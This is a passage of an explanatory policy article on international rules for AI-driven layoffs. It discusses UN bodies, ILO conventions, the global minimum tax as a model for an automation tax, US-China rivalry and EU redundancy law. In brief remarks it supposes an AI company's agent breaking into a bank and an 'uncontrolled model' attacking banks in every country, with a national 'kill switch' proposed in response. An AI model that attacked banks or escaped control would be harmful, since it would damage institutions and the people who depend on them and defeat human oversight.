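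The UN already has two bodies that could help prepare a framework. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum open to every country, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence. Neither can give orders to a government or a company. If governments asked, the panel could work out a common way to count jobs that employers cut or leave unfilled because of AI. Countries now count them so differently that it is hard to tell whether layoffs are spreading.

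At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Turning that political interest into an agreement within a year will be much harder. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

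Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed at the summit that an AI company should be liable when its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank, allAfrica reported. She also agreed that Barbados needs a "kill switch" so that it can stop using the company's models in a crisis. For a bank worried about attacks, these measures are more concrete than anything in the proposed framework. But a kill switch would be a poor remedy for layoffs, because the people a bank had already dismissed might no longer be available.

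### What a labour treaty can do

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency with 187 member states, is the more obvious place to negotiate rules on layoffs. Each member sends two delegates from government, one from employers and one from workers to the annual conference, and all four vote independently. The conference adopts treaties, called conventions, by a two-thirds majority of votes cast.

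An International Labour Organization (ILO) convention binds only the countries that ratify it. Each member government must put a new convention before its parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, but can decline to ratify it. A country that ratifies must bring its law into line and report regularly to the ILO, whose independent experts publish their criticisms. Unions and employers can file complaints. The ILO cannot fine a government, so it relies mainly on embarrassment. In 2000, it used a stronger power for the first time when it asked its members to review their dealings with Myanmar because of forced labour there.

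Delegates at the ILO's 2026 conference adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on work that people find through digital platforms, such as driving, deliveries and data labelling. The vote on 12 June was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. *ILO's Historic Convention 193 Sets Binding Rules for Platform Workers* (2026) listed the United States and New Zealand among the countries that voted against it, and the United Kingdom among those that abstained.

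According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the convention covers pay, safety, social security and whether platforms correctly classify workers as employees or self-employed. It also covers algorithmic management, the use of software to assign tasks, set pay or suspend workers' accounts. It applies to both employees and the self-employed (Eurofound, 2026).

This treaty covers labour platforms, so it would not have protected the people who lost their jobs at ANZ, a bank that employs its own staff. Even for platform workers, it deals more with how platforms treat them than with whether work is available. It could help a freelance translator if software unfairly blocked her account, but not if her customers stopped posting jobs because they used AI to translate their documents.

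An older ILO treaty, Convention 158 of 1982, is much closer to Matos's subject. It forbids employers to dismiss workers without a valid reason based on their conduct, their ability or the needs of the business. If the reason is economic, technological or structural, the employer must inform workers' representatives in good time, discuss with them how to avoid or soften the dismissals, and notify the authorities. Australia ratified the convention in 1993, and its law requiring employers to notify the government of larger redundancies is worded in much the same way.

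Only about 35 countries have ratified Convention 158 in more than forty years, and the United States, China and India are not among them. Even if every country ratified it, employers could still lay off large numbers of people because of AI, provided they had a genuine business need and followed the procedure, which gives workers warning and a chance to object.

A new convention could go further, for example by requiring a year's notice before an employer automated a whole department, but it would take time. The ILO put platform work on its agenda in 2023 and needed two rounds of negotiation, in 2025 and 2026, to agree on a text, which countries still have to ratify. If AI displaced workers as quickly as Amodei expects, many would lose their jobs before such a treaty applied to their employer.

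### The global minimum tax

A global agreement to charge companies for layoffs or automation would have to stop them from moving the work to countries that charged less. Governments have already tried to solve a similar problem, in which companies move profits to countries with lower taxes. In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, in talks run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

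If an Australian group reports $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, the agreement lets Australia charge the parent company another $10 million, bringing the total to 15%. The group gains nothing from the low rate, and the other country has a good reason to raise its own tax and collect the $10 million itself. The system can work without every country's consent because, if the parent company's home country does not apply the rules, other countries where the group operates can collect the missing tax.

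It has been less successful against a country powerful enough to retaliate. On returning to office in January 2025, President Donald Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. Congress considered a punitive tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American groups, but dropped it once the other members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to an exemption. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026. American multinationals must still pay any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned there, but other countries can no longer top up the tax on what they earn elsewhere. The companies remain subject to America's own minimum tax on foreign profits.

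The rest of the system survived, and Australia applies it. So a rule backed by most rich countries can outlast an American withdrawal, but with different treatment for American companies. An equivalent exemption from AI rules would be more damaging, because many of the companies that sell the most capable models, and many of the largest employers using them, are American.

The minimum tax contains a small reward for employing people. A corporate group can exclude some profit from the calculation based on its payroll in a country, and from 2033 this exclusion will be 5% of payroll. Dismissing someone on $100,000 would then expose another $5,000 of profit to a top-up tax of at most 15%, or $750, which is far too little to change a decision to replace that person with AI.

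### What a floor for automation taxes would need

Countries could try to apply the top-up rule from the global minimum corporate tax to a tax on automation. Suppose they agreed on a minimum of $10,000 for each job automated, and one country charged $2,000. If an Australian bank automated a job in that country, Australia would collect the other $8,000.

This might work for NAB's own offices in India and Vietnam, because the bank owns them and knows who works there, but it would work badly for an outside supplier. The minimum tax relies on ownership, as recorded in a group's accounts, and a bank that buys software testing from an independent foreign company does not own that company or see its payroll. To collect the $8,000, the Australian tax office would need to know how many testers the supplier had replaced and which customers they had worked for.

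Countries would also have to agree on what counts as an automated job. That would be harder than defining profit, which is already difficult but which companies have long recorded in audited accounts. Those accounts don't show how many people a company would employ without AI, and employers' own figures, such as NAB's 15, would be a poor substitute.

Governments could instead tax a fall in payroll relative to revenue, which auditors could check. A company whose payroll fell from 30% of revenue to 20% would owe tax on part of the difference. But the ratio would also fall if the company raised its prices or handed work to a contractor, and a new company with ten employees and a thousand AI agents would have no earlier payroll to compare with.

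Countries would also disagree about the rate. A charge of $10,000 is roughly a tenth of a typical Australian bank salary but more than a year's pay for many office workers in India. A minimum rate set as a percentage of wages would be fairer, but automation would be cheaper in absolute terms where wages are low. The agreement would also need to limit subsidies, because a government could collect the full tax and return it to companies as grants for buying AI.

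A common minimum notice period for layoffs would be much easier to run. Officials would still have to decide which employers it covered, but they could check compliance by counting days, without having to establish whether AI had caused the layoffs. It would delay the harm but would not make employers pay for it in full.

### The United States and China

Trump's position is the most immediate obstacle to international rules on AI. On 19 November 2026, a week after Matos spoke, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. In September, he had brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The industry is divided, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta want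 to develop AI as fast as possible.

Trump's administration has been willing to cooperate on narrower matters. In September it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Hotlines are useful between rivals because they require little trust. Reporting incidents is also a far smaller concession than letting foreigners influence how quickly American companies may develop AI or dismiss their staff.

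China presents itself as a supporter of global rules. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, and it favours a central role for the UN. It may still not accept a slowdown, especially one designed by American companies. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic has argued that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI, and that export controls protect the democracies' advantage in computing power.

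Keeping a US lead in AI conflicts with seeking a joint slowdown, because Chinese leaders could reasonably see the slowdown as a request to stay behind. On the other hand, a comfortable lead gives a country room to slow down for safety, and without one the United States might refuse to slow down at all. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued for talks despite the rivalry, beginning with shared definitions of urgent safety problems and the exchange of research. IFP also wanted the two governments to prepare ways of verifying an agreement before they needed one.

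Competition with China is a weaker objection to rules on layoffs than to rules on AI models. Chinese rulings already make it harder to dismiss workers merely because AI can do their jobs, so Australia would not be alone in protecting them, although most American employers can dismiss workers without a reason. Cheating would also be easier to notice, because a company can train a model in secret but thousands of dismissed workers are likely to talk. The objection is still serious for Australian exporters, which could lose business to Chinese or American companies that automated faster.

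### What poorer countries want

Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, had never taken part in talks on AI. The demands at Bridgetown were mostly for access: shared regional pools of AI chips, more investment, and the ability to test whether models work safely in local languages. A government that hopes AI will make up for a shortage of doctors may have little interest in a treaty to protect bank employees in Melbourne.

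Countries that earn money from offshored office work could gain from some international rules and lose from others. AI could now take over many of the jobs that Australian banks have moved to India and Vietnam, so a tax on automation in every country might protect Indian software testers as well as Australian ones. But Australian unions also want to discourage offshoring, and a rule that did so would put the Indian testers out of work, so India might well accept the tax but reject that rule.

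It is also unclear which countries would receive the tax revenue. If a bank in Australia pays an American company for AI that replaces workers in Vietnam, Vietnam loses the wages, while the bank and the AI company make their profits elsewhere. A global agreement on automation would appeal much more to Vietnam if some of the tax paid for retraining there. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries use AI, but it is not meant to compensate displaced workers.

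### Starting with fewer countries

A smaller group of countries could agree sooner, and the European Community is a good precedent for one that regulates layoffs. In 1973 the Dutch-German company AKZO planned to cut about 5,000 jobs. According to the Belgian labour lawyer Roger Blanpain, AKZO compared the cost of dismissals in the countries where it operated and made the cuts where they were cheapest. In 1975 the Community, which then had nine members, adopted common rules on mass redundancies.

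The rules now apply throughout the European Union. Employers planning redundancies above a certain number must consult workers' representatives to try to reach an agreement, and must notify the authorities. The redundancies normally cannot take effect until at least 30 days later. Countries can give workers more protection, and workers can enforce the rules in court. The rules do not limit how many people an employer dismisses, but they show that governments can agree on a binding minimum without a global agreement.

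The European countries already shared a market, a legislature and a court, advantages that a new group might lack. The nine countries on the Dutch government's list of Paris signatories share none of these, and together they produce only about an eighth of the world's output. In the ten-country example of automation, an agreement had to cover more than a third of the market before its members gained, counting only profits. The United States and China account for more than two fifths of world output, so a group with neither of them would need almost every other large economy.

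The Toda Peace Institute, a research body, argued that if advanced AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, the rules have to reach beyond a coalition of democracies, and those most exposed should help write them. It proposed a UN process on verification and an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

That argument is strong for model safety, because a single uncontrolled model could attack banks in every country, whether or not the country had signed the agreement. It is weaker for layoffs. If a company in a country outside the group dismisses half its staff, members suffer mainly through lost exports and cheaper competition, and both effects grow as more companies do the same. Each new member therefore makes an agreement on layoffs somewhat more useful, and countries whose employers mostly serve local customers can begin with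 little risk.

If a small group of countries starts first, its members may write rules to suit themselves and expect others to accept them later. Poorer countries had a similar complaint about the minimum tax, which gives an early claim to the top-up to the parent company's home country, often a rich one. A group that began with notice and consultation would have fewer such conflicts than one that began with a tax, because there would be no revenue to divide.

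Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Australia, the United States, China and India are members. Australia could propose adding a common minimum notice period for mass layoffs, whatever their cause. This would be far less than Matos's warning implies, but it would give people who lose their jobs more than any current proposal does.
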